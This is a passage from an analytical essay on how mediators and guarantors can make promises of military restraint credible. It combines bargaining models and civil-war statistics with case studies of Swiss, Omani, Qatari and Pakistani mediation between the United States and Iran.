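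In a single encounter, a mediator can be honest with both players only if it would rather see both defect than see either exploit the other. Kydd calls such a mediator exploitation averse. A mediator that cares only about cooperation loses nothing by vouching for a cheat, so it vouches for every player, and its assurances don't change what anyone believes. A mediator that favours one player wants the other to risk cooperating, so it cannot give the other an honest warning.

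The trust model is the better guide to a promise to stop, where only the target needs reassurance. Kydd notes that a mediator biased towards one player can still be honest to that player about the other. A friend of the target can therefore vouch for the striker, because it does not want the target to be ruined by holding back and trusting a false promise. The 2003 model also supports choosing the target's friend to deliver the threat that accompanies the promise. The target thus has reason to believe its friend on both points, that the striker will stop if the target holds back and will escalate if it does not.

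### What a mediator must stand to lose

A version of the earlier belief test shows how much the mediator must care. The target again starts with a belief of 0.5 that the striker's aims are limited. A mediator has talked to the striker's officials and reads their aims correctly 80% of the time, so a favourable reading raises its own belief to 0.8 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.2.

Suppose the mediator gains 10 if the target holds back and the striker stops, loses L if the target holds back and the striker goes on, and gets 0 if the target fights back. If the target would hold back on the mediator's word, a mediator who believes the striker will stop with probability m expects 10m − L(1 − m) from an endorsement, and endorses only when this is positive.

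| Mediator's loss L if the striker deceives the target | Expected result of endorsing after a favourable reading | Expected result of endorsing after an unfavourable reading | Target's belief after hearing from the mediator | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8, so it endorses | +2, so it endorses | 0.50 | Fights back |
| 20 | +4, so it endorses | −14, so it refuses | 0.80 after an endorsement, 0.20 after a refusal | Holds back only after an endorsement |
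| 50 | −2, so it refuses | −38, so it refuses | 0.50 | Fights back |

The mediator is useful only if L is between 2.5 and 40, because it endorses every striker when L is lower, and when L is higher it is so protective of the target that it endorses none.

A neighbour within reach of the target's missiles may not be a credible guarantor at all. It would suffer if the target retaliated, so it may want the target to hold back even if the attack is unlimited. Similarly, in Kydd's trust model, if war would harm the mediator too much, it will say anything to prevent one, so its assurances lose their value.

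A reputation for honesty can take the place of sympathy for the target. In a repeated version of the model, nobody hires a mediator again once it has vouched for a player who then cheats. With the table's numbers, even a mediator with no other stake would refuse to vouch after an unfavourable reading if its future work were worth more than 2.5. Kydd suggests that states specializing in conflict resolution, such as the Scandinavian countries, could have this incentive. But the value of a single success can outweigh that of later work. If peace in this crisis were worth 100 to the mediator instead of 10, its future work would have to be worth more than 25 to make it refuse.

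Reputation also gives a mediator a reason to vouch for nobody. In Kydd's model, a mediator who warns each player against the other is certain to keep its job, because it has endorsed no one who could prove untrustworthy. In practice, a professional intermediary can get the same protection by delivering messages without comment.

Kydd's 2003 paper raises another reason a suitable mediator may be hard to find. Haig could judge British intentions because he had spent years working with British officials, but that closeness made Argentina doubt him. The target may trust its own friends, but the striker is unlikely to show them its war plans.

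### What the statistical studies find about bias

Scholars who compare large numbers of mediation attempts disagree about whether bias helps. Burcu Savun's 2008 study of international disputes found that mediators were more successful if they had good information about the disputants and leaned towards one of them. Menninga explains in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2024) that Savun distinguishes a mediator's bias towards one side from its relative bias, which accounts for its ties to both, and argues that relative bias matters more. By that measure, a state allied with both disputants may not be biased.

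*International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber 2012) concludes that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. The evidence for this claim is qualitative, so it does not statistically refute Savun. Beber argues more broadly that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to offer help. If he is right, the mediators in the data are a poor sample of those who might have served, and their average record understates what a well-chosen mediator could do.

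*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus 2006) finds in both a model and a quantitative analysis that impartial mediators generally do better. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Kydd points out that Rauchhaus's neutral mediator wants a compromise between the two sides' positions, whereas the unbiased mediator in Kydd's 2003 model does not care what they agree on. A mediator who wants a compromise has a reason to oppose cheating by either side.

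Research on civil wars gives this idea some support. Menninga studied mediation attempts between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which involved several mediators. An agreement was more likely when each side had a sympathetic mediator on the team, but only if the team was small. *Leanings and Dealings* finds that international organizations mediating in civil wars from 1975 to 2004 did better when their members supported both sides than when their members stayed disinterested. Menninga also cites Isak Svensson's finding that mediators biased towards the government made an agreement more likely, while those biased towards the rebels had no effect.

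All these results have a selection problem. Governments and rebels tend to call in a mediator when they cannot settle a dispute themselves, so mediated disputes are harder to resolve than average. Comparing mediated disputes with unmediated ones can therefore make mediation look harmful even where it helps. Comparisons between mediators can be distorted in a similar way, because a state with a large stake may step into wars that impartial states avoid. Researchers can adjust for visible differences between wars, such as their length, but they cannot observe how close the parties privately thought they were to a deal.

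The studies also measure whether the parties reached an agreement or stopped fighting. None measures whether a state under attack came to believe that the attack was limited. Rebels negotiating over months also have more time to test a mediator than a government under air attack does. The findings are therefore weak evidence about promises to stop an attack, but they give little reason to prefer a mediator who does not care about the outcome.

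### Switzerland as a protecting power

When two states break off diplomatic relations, each can ask a third state, called a protecting power, to look after its interests in the other's capital. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980* explains that the arrangement needs the consent of all three states. Much of the work is routine. The Swiss section in Tehran processes passport applications and helps American citizens, which gives its diplomats a reason to stay in regular contact with both governments.

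Switzerland first served as a protecting power in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and represented as many as 35 countries during the Second World War, according to Welti (2026), in *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*. It represented the United States in Cuba from 1961 to 2015. The United States broke off relations with Iran in April 1980, during the hostage crisis, and Switzerland agreed in May to represent American interests there. Pakistan represents Iran in Washington.

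In *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis*, Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon (2020) describe how Swiss diplomats carry messages between the two governments, a job the diplomats call "the postman". The messages go through an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy in Tehran, on a government network that also connects the foreign ministry in Bern and the embassy in Washington. Only the most senior officials have the key cards. Former ambassadors told the reporters that both governments could trust a message to arrive quickly, stay confidential and reach only the right people.

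Switzerland also gains from acting as an intermediary. During the 2020 crisis, it was seeking American approval for its banks to finance food and medicine exports to Iran. It therefore had good reason to keep Washington's goodwill, which an honest warning to Tehran about American plans could have badly damaged. Iran could rely on the Swiss to deliver an American promise, but it had much less reason to trust their judgment of whether the promise was sincere.

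### The messages of January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qasem Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. President Trump said he had acted "to stop a war", according to New Lines Magazine's *Target Trump*. Iran's supreme leader promised severe revenge.

The United States sent its first message as soon as it had confirmed Soleimani's death. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, took it to Zarif early that Friday morning. Hinshaw and colleagues report that it urged Iran not to escalate. Nothing in their account suggests that the message promised American restraint in return, so it may have been a warning rather than an assurance.

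In his first reply, Zarif called Pompeo a bully and blamed the United States for all the problems, according to an American official. Iran's foreign ministry also protested publicly through the Swiss. Swissinfo's *Swiss diplomat to Tehran summoned after Iranian general killed* (2020) reports Bern's confirmation that Iran summoned the embassy's chargé d'affaires that day under the mandate.

On 4 January Trump tweeted that he had picked 52 Iranian targets to hit if Iran attacked Americans or American assets. Swissinfo reported that Iran summoned the Swiss envoy again the next day to protest. That day Zarif called in the ambassador and gave him a message for Washington, which American officials described as more restrained. The two reports may concern the same meeting, in which case Iran used a public complaint to pass on a calmer private message.

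Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases housing American troops in Iraq on 8 January. Early reports said nobody was hurt, but more than 100 soldiers later turned out to have brain injuries. Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, citing The New York Times, describes an encrypted fax sent to the United States after the attack. The fax said the missiles were Iran's retaliation for Soleimani's killing and that the retaliation would end there.

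In this exchange Iran had struck, and the United States had to decide whether to believe its promise to stop. Switzerland delivered the promise, and there is no sign that it offered an opinion on it. Washington had other evidence. Iran had warned the Iraqi government shortly before the attack, no American had died, and Zarif announced publicly that Iran had concluded its response. Trump said later that day that Iran appeared to be standing down, and he did not retaliate.

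The evidence was mixed on whether Iran had meant to limit the damage. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, thought the missiles were intended to kill and that early warning and protective measures had saved the troops. But whatever Iran had intended, no Americans were killed, which gave Trump a chance to stop without having to explain any deaths.

Iran's armed forces were less convinced of American restraint, and the American messages Zarif had read did not remove their fear of a counterattack. A few hours after the missile attack, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said its forces were on high alert for an American counterattack and the unit had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile.

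Both sides held back mostly out of self-interest. Trump had killed the man he wanted to kill and did not want a long war in an election year. Iran needed to retaliate visibly but would have lost badly in a full-scale war. Each could also see the other's next move within hours, which reduced its need to trust a promise.

The channel probably made it easier for them to act on those interests. Zarif could be calmer in a private message than in public, and Washington could be confident that the message was his because it came through the Swiss. Officials in both countries told Hinshaw and colleagues that the private messages were far more measured than the public threats, and American officials said the messages had helped to prevent miscalculation. But most of these officials were anonymous, and they had a reason to present the crisis as well managed. Even Welti, who represented American interests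 in Tehran and thinks such channels prevent escalation, writes that he "can only assume" how the messages were passed.

The channel was less useful when one side wanted to fight. Swissinfo notes that the United States and Iran had recently held indirect talks in Geneva when the 2026 war broke out. The Nightly's *All the President's men* reports that the Oman-mediated negotiations gave Trump time to complete a military build-up.

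### Israel's strike on Doha

Mediators can become targets. Qatar was one of the main mediators in the war in Gaza and had hosted the Hamas office for years, originally at Washington's request. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Doha, Qatar's capital, where Hamas leaders had gathered to discuss an American ceasefire proposal. The attack killed five Hamas members and a Qatari security officer but missed the senior leaders.

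Qatar also hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, but this did not protect it from the strike. The White House said Trump had ordered his envoy to warn the Qataris, while Qatar's government said the call came ten minutes after the explosions began. A mediator normally offers its guests at least a safe place to talk, and the strike showed that Qatar could not guarantee even that against a close partner of the United States, its own protector.

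On 29 September, during a visit to the White House, Netanyahu called the Qatari prime minister to apologize for violating Qatar's sovereignty and promised not to do so again. The same day, Trump signed an executive order committing the United States to treat any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security, and to respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. The Senate did not ratify the pledge, and a later president can withdraw it with a signature. Qatar kept mediating and helped broker a ceasefire in Gaza in October.

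The pledge may have made Qatar safer as a host, but it also gave Qatar more to lose by contradicting Washington when the United States is the striker. In the table, the mediator that would lose 20 if the striker deceived the target refuses to endorse the promise after an unfavourable reading, because it expects to lose 14 by endorsing it. If it would lose American protection worth 15 by refusing, it endorses the promise anyway, and a target that knows this learns nothing from the endorsement.

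## Oman, Pakistan and Qatar in the Iran war of 2026

Five months after Trump's pledge to Qatar, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Qatar and Pakistan became the main mediators of the war. Oman had mediated the talks before the attack and returned in July to negotiate over the Strait of Hormuz. In June the mediators obtained a written American promise not to attack Iran again, but the United States was bombing Iran three weeks later.

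### Oman's announcement of 27 February

Oman brought American and Iranian negotiators together in Geneva on Thursday 26 February. The next day its foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, met Vice President JD Vance and then told the American network CBS that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium, which he called "a very important breakthrough", according to TRT World. He said Iran would accept verification and irreversibly convert its existing stock into fuel, and he thought the two governments could settle everything else within three months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February.

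Albusaidi was vouching for Iran to the United States, which was the striker in this case. Washington had reason to discount what he said. Oman lies across the strait from Iran and had much to lose from a war, so it might have announced progress whether or not Iran was sincere. Suppose Washington saw a 50% chance that Iran would give up its path to a bomb. If Oman would announce a breakthrough 90% of the time when Iran was sincere and 70% when it was not, the announcement should raise Washington's estimate only to about 56%.

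The offer also left out Iran's missiles, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio had insisted any deal cover. When CBS asked about them, Albusaidi answered, "I believe Iran is open to discuss everything." He could describe the nuclear offer in detail because he had just helped negotiate it, but he had only an impression of Iran's position on missiles.

The Trump administration may have rejected the offer as too small, or it may have decided to attack before Albusaidi spoke, in which case no Iranian offer would have mattered. Iran had little reason to prefer the first explanation, because Israel and then the United States had also attacked it in June 2025 while Oman was mediating.

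### What the Islamabad Memorandum promised

A ceasefire followed in April, and the mediators then worked on a fuller agreement. Pakistani officials spent weeks on late-night calls and competing drafts before Qatar helped close the deal, as Sayeed, Mills and colleagues (2026) report in *High-wire diplomacy delivered US-Iran deal but hardest stage lies ahead, sources say*. The Jerusalem Post's analysis of the talks that followed, *Swiss talks put Qatar, Pakistan at the center of US-Iran de-escalation*, credits Qatar with diplomatic experience and Pakistan with military weight and renewed influence in Washington.

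President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding on 17 June. The prime minister of Pakistan also signed it, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), which reproduces the text. Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) also reproduces it, and Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* transcribes an American official's reading of it to reporters. The three versions differ only in minor wording and punctuation.

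Seven of the fourteen clauses bear most directly on whether either side could trust the other to stop fighting:

| Clause | What the two governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To end military operations on all fronts, including Lebanon, and not to attack or threaten each other | What would happen to a side that did |
| 4 | The United States would lift its naval blockade within 30 days, and withdraw its forces from Iran's vicinity within 30 days after a final deal | What would happen to those forces if there was no final deal |
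| 5 | Iran would use its "best efforts" to arrange safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, free of charge for 60 days | Whether ships could use a route that Iran had not arranged |
| 9 | Iran would keep its nuclear program as it was, and the United States would add no sanctions or forces | Who would check |
| 12 | To set up an "executive mechanism" to monitor the agreement | Its members, its powers and its starting date |
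| 13 | To negotiate the final deal once both sides had begun to carry out clauses 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11, and as long as they continued | Who would decide whether they were doing so |
| 14 | To have a binding Security Council resolution endorse the final deal | Any endorsement of the memorandum itself |

Clause 1 is an unusually broad assurance. It rules out "any military operation" and even the threat of force, with no exception for a limited strike or for punishing a breach of another clause. It is easy to break because it is so broad. Trump and Iran's leaders had threatened each other throughout the war, and one more threat from either side would have violated it.

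The clause also commits the two governments' "allies in the current war", who were to make the same declaration "by signing this MoU". Israel was the main American ally in the war, but NPR names only the American, Iranian and Pakistani leaders as signatories. Trump's promise to Iran therefore depended partly on Israel, which had not signed.

The memorandum set no penalty for breaking its terms. If one side broke a term, the other could only withhold what it had promised in return. Iran could lose the waivers to sell oil and the access to frozen funds offered in clauses 10 and 11, and the reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion proposed in clause 6. The United States could lose the nuclear talks and the reopening of the strait. By the breach test, the prospect of these losses could restrain Washington only while it valued the talks and believed it needed Iran's cooperation to get ships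 through the strait.

The agreement was also weakest at the start. The negotiators allowed 60 days to reach a final deal, a period both sides could agree to extend, and left the UN resolution and the withdrawal of American forces until after that deal. In the meantime, Iran had to rely on the promise in clause 1 while the forces that had attacked it were still nearby.

### Pakistan's signature and the Bürgenstock cell

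Pakistan's signature did not oblige it to do anything under the memorandum. The opening sentence names only Iran and the United States as parties, and none of the fourteen clauses requires Pakistan to monitor compliance, settle disputes or respond to a breach. The signature made Pakistan a witness that could confirm both presidents had accepted the same text. This was useful because they signed remotely and their governments had been exchanging rival drafts. The signature also tied Pakistan's reputation to the agreement, although nobody could blame Pakistan for not enforcing terms it had never agreed to enforce.

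American and Iranian negotiators met at Bürgenstock, a Swiss mountain resort. On Sunday 21 June, Qatar and Pakistan, which were mediating, announced that the parties had agreed there to set up a "de-confliction cell", a point of contact meant to keep incidents from turning into fighting. Sio (2026) reports that the cell would involve the United States, Iran and Lebanon, that Qatar and Pakistan would facilitate it, and that it was meant to make sure everyone observed the halt to military operations in Lebanon.

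Beginning with Lebanon made sense, because Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, had warned on 16 June that any further Israeli attack there would breach the memorandum, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV in *War will not end without Israel halting Lebanon attacks, occupation* (2026). But Israel was not among the cell's announced members, so Iran could complain about an Israeli strike only to the Americans and the mediators. The cell also did not cover the Strait of Hormuz, where the agreement broke down.

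### How the agreement broke down in July

Oman and Iran said in June that they would discuss charging ships for services in the strait, which Washington opposed. Oman also announced that ships could pass through its own waters. The announcement angered Tehran, which responded with what The Korea Times calls "a pattern of escalation". The United States then resumed its attacks, aiming to end Iran's control of the strait.

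In a statement on 10 July, which the Iranian agency Mehr News (2026) published in full, Iran's ambassador to the UN, Amir Saeid Iravani, said that the United States had struck southern cities and several Gulf islands on 7 and 8 July. He called this a "material breach" of clause 1. He also claimed that the memorandum made Iran exclusively responsible for shipping in the strait, so anyone who set up "parallel arrangements" was violating it. He said Iran would keep to the agreement only if the United States did.

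Trump blamed Iran. By 10 July he had declared the June ceasefire "over", although he said he had accepted an Iranian request to resume negotiations (Güldoğan 2026). Months later he was still complaining that the Iranians "haven't lived up to what they were supposed to be doing".

The text supports each side on one point. Clause 5 put Iran in charge of arranging safe passage and clearing mines, but it did not include the word "exclusively", and it required Iran to discuss the strait's future with Oman in line with the rights of coastal states. Iran therefore had a weak case against ships using Omani waters. But even if Iran broke clause 5 by obstructing those ships, clause 1 had no exception allowing the United States to respond by bombing. Clause 13 allowed Washington at most to suspend the talks.

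No one had the authority to settle this argument. If the monitoring mechanism in clause 12 had been working, it could have established which ships Iran had stopped and whether Iran had fired first. A president determined to attack could still have done so, but a false account would have been harder to sustain with Gulf governments, some of which had already refused to help with American operations.

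Oman may also have weakened the only penalty that Iran could impose. As long as ships needed Iran's cooperation, an American attack put the reopening of the strait at risk. A route through Omani waters, protected by American forces, made ships less dependent on that cooperation. Oman had its own rights and trade to consider, and it had not promised to protect Iran's leverage. Still, when a target relies on its ability to retaliate, a mediator's practical help to the other side may reduce what the attacker risks.

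### The Omani visit to Tehran

The best evidence that a mediator held back an American attack comes from late July. According to an Axios report relayed by The Korea Times, the Pentagon presented Trump with a plan to strike Iran for a fourteenth consecutive night. He refused to approve it after an Omani delegation had reached Tehran to discuss a new arrangement for reopening the strait. Iran and Oman held several rounds of talks on 24 and 25 July, and Iran said on the second day that it had recorded no American attacks.

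Iran's statement confirms that the strikes paused, but only the Axios report explains why. Its explanation is plausible because Oman shares the strait with Iran, and an agreement between the two could have given Trump the open passage he was bombing to obtain. Oman had given him a reason to pause without making it any harder to resume, and he lost little by waiting because he could order the strikes the following night. The talks did not reopen the strait at once, and on 26 July Iranian forces stopped six vessels that were trying to pass.

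Qatari negotiators travelled to Tehran on the night of 2 November, and overnight the United States struck the Iranian island of Qeshm. *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite diplomatic push, Iranian official says* (Hafezi and Choukeir, 2026) quotes an American official who described the attack as "defensive" and aimed at anti-aircraft missiles that Iran had used against American assets. Another official said that the attack appeared limited and did not signal a return to major combat. These promises of limited aims resembled those of June 2025, and Iran had even less reason to believe them.

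### What a UN resolution would have added

Clause 14 promised Iran a binding Security Council resolution at the end of the process. In July 2015 the Council had already endorsed Iran's nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers by unanimously adopting Resolution 2231. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its terms. The Council did not penalize the United States, which could have vetoed any attempt.

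The resolution's only automatic penalty, the return of UN sanctions known as snapback, applied only to Iran. Leaving the deal did put the United States at a disadvantage in 2020, when most Council members rejected its attempt to use snapback, arguing that it was no longer a participant.

Governments now disagree about whether the resolution is still in force. In his statement of 10 July, Iravani said that it had expired on 18 October 2025 and that Britain, France and Germany had no right to trigger snapback the month before. By his account, France, Britain and the United States said it was still in force, while Russia and China opposed holding a Council meeting on it that day. Pakistan, a Council member, abstained on whether to hold the meeting.

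Much of Resolution 2231 only "calls upon" states to act, and lawyers have argued over how far it bound the United States to the 2015 nuclear deal. The word "binding" in clause 14 may have been meant to avoid a repeat of that argument. But the UN Charter already prohibits attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, and a second prohibition would not by itself have made the consequences of an attack worse for the United States. The new resolution would have been more useful as an agreed limit, which in Voeten's account helps other governments to resist a powerful state together.

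A resolution would change the breach test only if it penalized the attacker without a vote, as snapback did to Iran. The Council could decide, for example, that UN sanctions on Iran would end permanently if the United States attacked it. The United States would have to accept that clause in advance, and it could keep its own sanctions, which cause much of the economic damage.

Iran also objects to the Council's actions during the war. On 13 November its deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, rejected Resolution 2817, adopted earlier in 2026. Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade* reports his complaint that the resolution did not identify the United States and Israel as the aggressors or recognize Iran's right to defend itself. The American veto made it very unlikely that any resolution would name the United States as an aggressor. Iran has nevertheless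 kept appealing to the Council, and in July Iravani asked it to make the United States honour the memorandum. Tehran apparently still sees some value in the Council's support.

### Iran's conditions and Qatar's draft

During the UN General Assembly in September, Iran offered to reopen the strait within seven days if the United States met seven conditions. Araqchi discussed them with Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, but Trump rejected the plan, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran stands firm on Hormuz plan after US rejection* (2026). The United States later sent a reply through Qatar. On 11 October Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, called the reply "insufficient" (Reuters, *Iran says US response to its proposal to reopen Hormuz was 'insufficient'*, 2026).

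Iran has not published the full list of conditions. Yeni Şafak's *Iran rejects US response as 'not convincing' on Hormuz demands* lists them as a ceasefire across the region, the release of frozen assets, war reparations, the withdrawal of American forces, and an end to oil sanctions, the blockade and threats against Iran. Most of these would compensate Iran or relieve the pressure on it. Only the withdrawal of forces would make a new attack physically harder, though less than it seems, because American bombers can reach Iran from other continents. Rezaei acknowledged this when he threatened to hit American bases in Europe if aircraft took off from them to bomb Iran, a remark quoted in Hindustan Times' *Iran sets 7 conditions for reopening Strait of Hormuz*.

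According to an Associated Press account cited in the same article, Iran wanted the strait to reopen on the sixth day after the United States met its demands, and talks on a final agreement to begin on the seventh. Iran was asking for an expensive proof of good faith, which a United States planning another attack would be reluctant to give. But a United States with limited aims might also refuse, because Iran could take the money and keep the strait closed, so Iran could learn little from a refusal. Rubio rejected the demands on 8 November, calling them "outrageous and ridiculous", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Iran Responds to Rubio's Rejection of Its Peace Proposal* on the anti-war site Antiwar.com.

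Qatar had tried to solve this problem by having the two sides act in turn. On 25 October its mediators gave Iran a draft deal that set daily steps for each side over seven days, with several countries as guarantors (Reuters, *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war*). Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days*, citing Al Arabiya, adds that independent verifiers would check each phase before the next began. Mediators and guarantors would handle complaints about delays or violations, and China might be one of the guarantors. The reported terms do not require guarantors to penalize violations.

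Small steps limit how much either side can lose by trusting the other. Suppose each side's concessions are worth 70. If the United States has to deliver everything first, it risks losing all 70. If each side delivers one seventh a day and a verifier checks before the next instalment, neither can lose more than about 10 before discovering that the other has cheated.

Exchanging concessions in instalments works for money, oil licences and shipping, but a promise not to attack cannot be divided in the same way. Iran can infer very little about the following week from a day without bombing, and the United States can resume its attacks after Iran has delivered the last instalment. Iran could respond by closing the strait again, but it could not take back uranium that had left the country.

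The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025, and nobody outside Iran knows how much of it survived. The Qatari draft would have Iran send this material abroad or lower its enrichment. In November Araqchi ruled out sending it abroad but was willing to discuss a "fair solution", according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). Iranian officials had earlier suggested diluting it under the agency's supervision.

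Whether giving up the uranium would make Iran safer depends on what the United States wants. If the United States cares only about the nuclear program, it would have much less reason to attack again once the stockpile was gone. If it wants to bring down the government, Iran would lose one of its best bargaining chips and still face an attack. Iran's uncertainty about American aims therefore makes the commitment problem harder to solve, because Iran is reluctant to make the concession that could reduce what the United States would gain from another war.

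### Where the mediation stood in early December

Araqchi told a state-owned newspaper in November that Iran wanted an agreement that would rule out another war. Before going any further, it wanted guarantees that Washington was serious. He saw no point in a deal that the other side would break two months later, and said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement. The strikes that Iran reported to the UN came about three weeks after the signing, so he may have been counting from a later date or to an earlier clash. He also said that the Islamabad Memorandum was "no longer on the table", according to Asianet Newsable's *Tehran Demands Guarantees Before Any Future Agreements With Washington*.

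Hindustan Times, citing Al Arabiya, reports that Washington also wanted a guarantee, a written promise from Iran to eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment. The mediators could carry both sides' demands and help word the replies, but they could not show either Iran or Trump that the other would keep a promise.

The United States and Iran did not agree on whether they were negotiating. On 3 November a Doha newspaper reported that Washington had approved a Qatari draft, but when Trump met the Qatari mediators at the White House on 9 November, he did not accept Iran's terms. On 11 November Iran's parliamentary speaker and lead negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said that Iran was still waiting for an official American answer. Shafaq News' *Iran's Ghalibaf links Hormuz reopening to seven conditions* also cites an Axios report that Rubio told other foreign ministers about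 a "third option" of keeping up the economic pressure without resuming the war or accepting a bad agreement.

That option left little for a mediator to do. On 1 December Trump told reporters, "We're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form." He said he wanted a long-term end to the war and was not seeking to change Iran's leadership, though it would be fine if that happened (Reuters, *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran*, 2026). An Iranian official could read this as a statement of limited aims or as a sign that Trump might welcome wider ones.

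Qatar said the same day that it was in contact with all the parties and still hoped to revive the talks. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships through the strait, while Iran was demanding that ships use its route, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres thought a deal was still "achievable" if Iran could keep limited enrichment in return for free navigation. Trump had repeatedly said he would decide what to do next only after the New Year. American forces in the region remained ready to attack but had no order to do so, according to the Polish radio station RMF24 in *Trump zmienia zdanie ws. Iranu*.

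## Guarantors who promise to punish a breach

Qatar's draft of October 2026 provided for guarantors but reportedly gave them no penalty to impose, so they would have been able to do little more than witness a breach. A mediator can only vouch for the striker's intentions, but a guarantor that can punish a breach may restrain even a striker that wants to go further.

### Making the punishment credible

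In the earlier example of the breach test, a striker that would gain 30 by going further and faces a penalty of 50 stops only if it sees at least a 60% chance of punishment. The guarantor must notice the breach, accept that its promise covers it, and then decide to act, so the chance of punishment can fall short of 60% even when each step is likely. If the striker puts the chances of these steps at 90%, 80% and 80%, each given the one before, the chance of punishment is only 58% and the striker goes on. If clearer wording raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%, the total rises to 68% and the striker stops.

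The guarantor must also be able to hurt the striker, either by force or, if the striker depends on it as an ally, by cutting off weapons, credit or fuel.

A guarantor may have little reason to punish a breach once it has happened, because the target has already suffered and punishing the striker may only add to the guarantor's own losses. Suppose the guarantor would lose 40 by punishing the striker and 35, in security and reputation, by doing nothing. It will do nothing, and a striker that can work this out will ignore its promise. If the guarantor has stationed soldiers where the striker would have to attack them, their deaths might raise the loss from doing nothing to 45, and the guarantor would then punish the striker. Such a force, called a tripwire, can deter an attack that it is far too small to stop.

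A guarantor is unlikely to notice or prove a breach if nobody has agreed what to look for. PeaceRep, a research group on peace agreements, points out that when Trump announced the Iran ceasefire of April 2026, he did not say how a third party would monitor it or which military actions would violate it. Sabotage is harder to identify than an air raid, because damage to a factory may look like an accident and the attacker can deny involvement.

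A guarantor that would rather not fight will look for reasons why its promise does not apply, and phrases such as "consult" or "appropriate measures" provide them. It is better to specify a trigger that everyone can recognize, such as troops crossing a certain line, and the response that will follow. In a commentary on Ukraine, Geopolitical Monitor recommends sanctions and aid that would start automatically. But governments rarely accept an automatic duty to go to war. Even NATO's founding treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, lets each member take "such action as it deems necessary".

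### How a guarantee can make war more likely

A guarantor that promises to punish a breach may be drawn into a war it does not want. Stronger measures to make the promise credible also make it harder for the guarantor to stay out when the quarrel turns out to be foolish or partly the protected state's fault.

Protection can also encourage the target to take more risks. Suppose a government would gain 10 by secretly rebuilding its missile force, but would lose 40 if the striker attacked again in response. If it sees a 50% chance of that attack, its expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain, so it does not rebuild. If a guarantee cuts the chance to 20%, the expected loss falls to 8 and the government rebuilds.

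A guarantor can try to keep the target from acting recklessly by promising protection only while the target keeps its side of the bargain. But the striker can then excuse an attack by alleging a violation or provoking one. The guarantor has to choose between protecting a reckless target and giving the striker this excuse, unless it has inspectors whose findings both sides accept.

### Walter's evidence from civil wars

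The best-known evidence for guarantees comes from political scientist Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. Walter argues that this is because a civil war settlement requires each side to give up its separate army when no neutral police or courts can protect it. Disarming in stages does not help, because each side eventually becomes too weak to defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. Even a 5% risk of annihilation may make a plan unacceptable.

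An outside power can protect both sides through this period. Walter argues that for its guarantee to be believable, the guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks the treaty, and a way to show resolve, such as troops already in place. When Rhodesia's war ended in 1979, British and Commonwealth soldiers joined the rebel forces at their assembly points. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe called this "the really vital element", because it restrained the Rhodesian forces.

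Walter tested the argument on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. A settlement counted as successful if both combatants had bargained over it and survived as political forces, and if it ended the war for at least five years.

| Outside guarantee | What Walter required | Wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 35 | 2 |
| Weak | A public promise to intervene, from the guarantor's leader or envoy | 1 | 1 |
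| Moderate | At least 500 soldiers in place before the treaty took effect | 3 | 3 |
| Strong | At least 10,000 soldiers | 2 | 2 |

Comparing six successes in six wars with a guarantee to two in 35 without one exaggerates the guarantee's effect, because in 24 of those 35 wars the two sides never held serious talks. The difference is still large among the 17 wars with serious talks, where all six with a guarantee reached a lasting settlement, compared with two of the eleven without one. The two lasting settlements without a guarantee, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, also fit the theory, since neither side in either war had an organized army of its own to give up.

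But six cases are very few, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that would have lasted anyway. The five-year limit also makes guarantees look more effective. Sudan's 1972 settlement counts as a success, though civil war returned in 1983. So does the Syrian-backed agreement in Lebanon in 1976, although most histories date the civil war there from 1975 to 1990.

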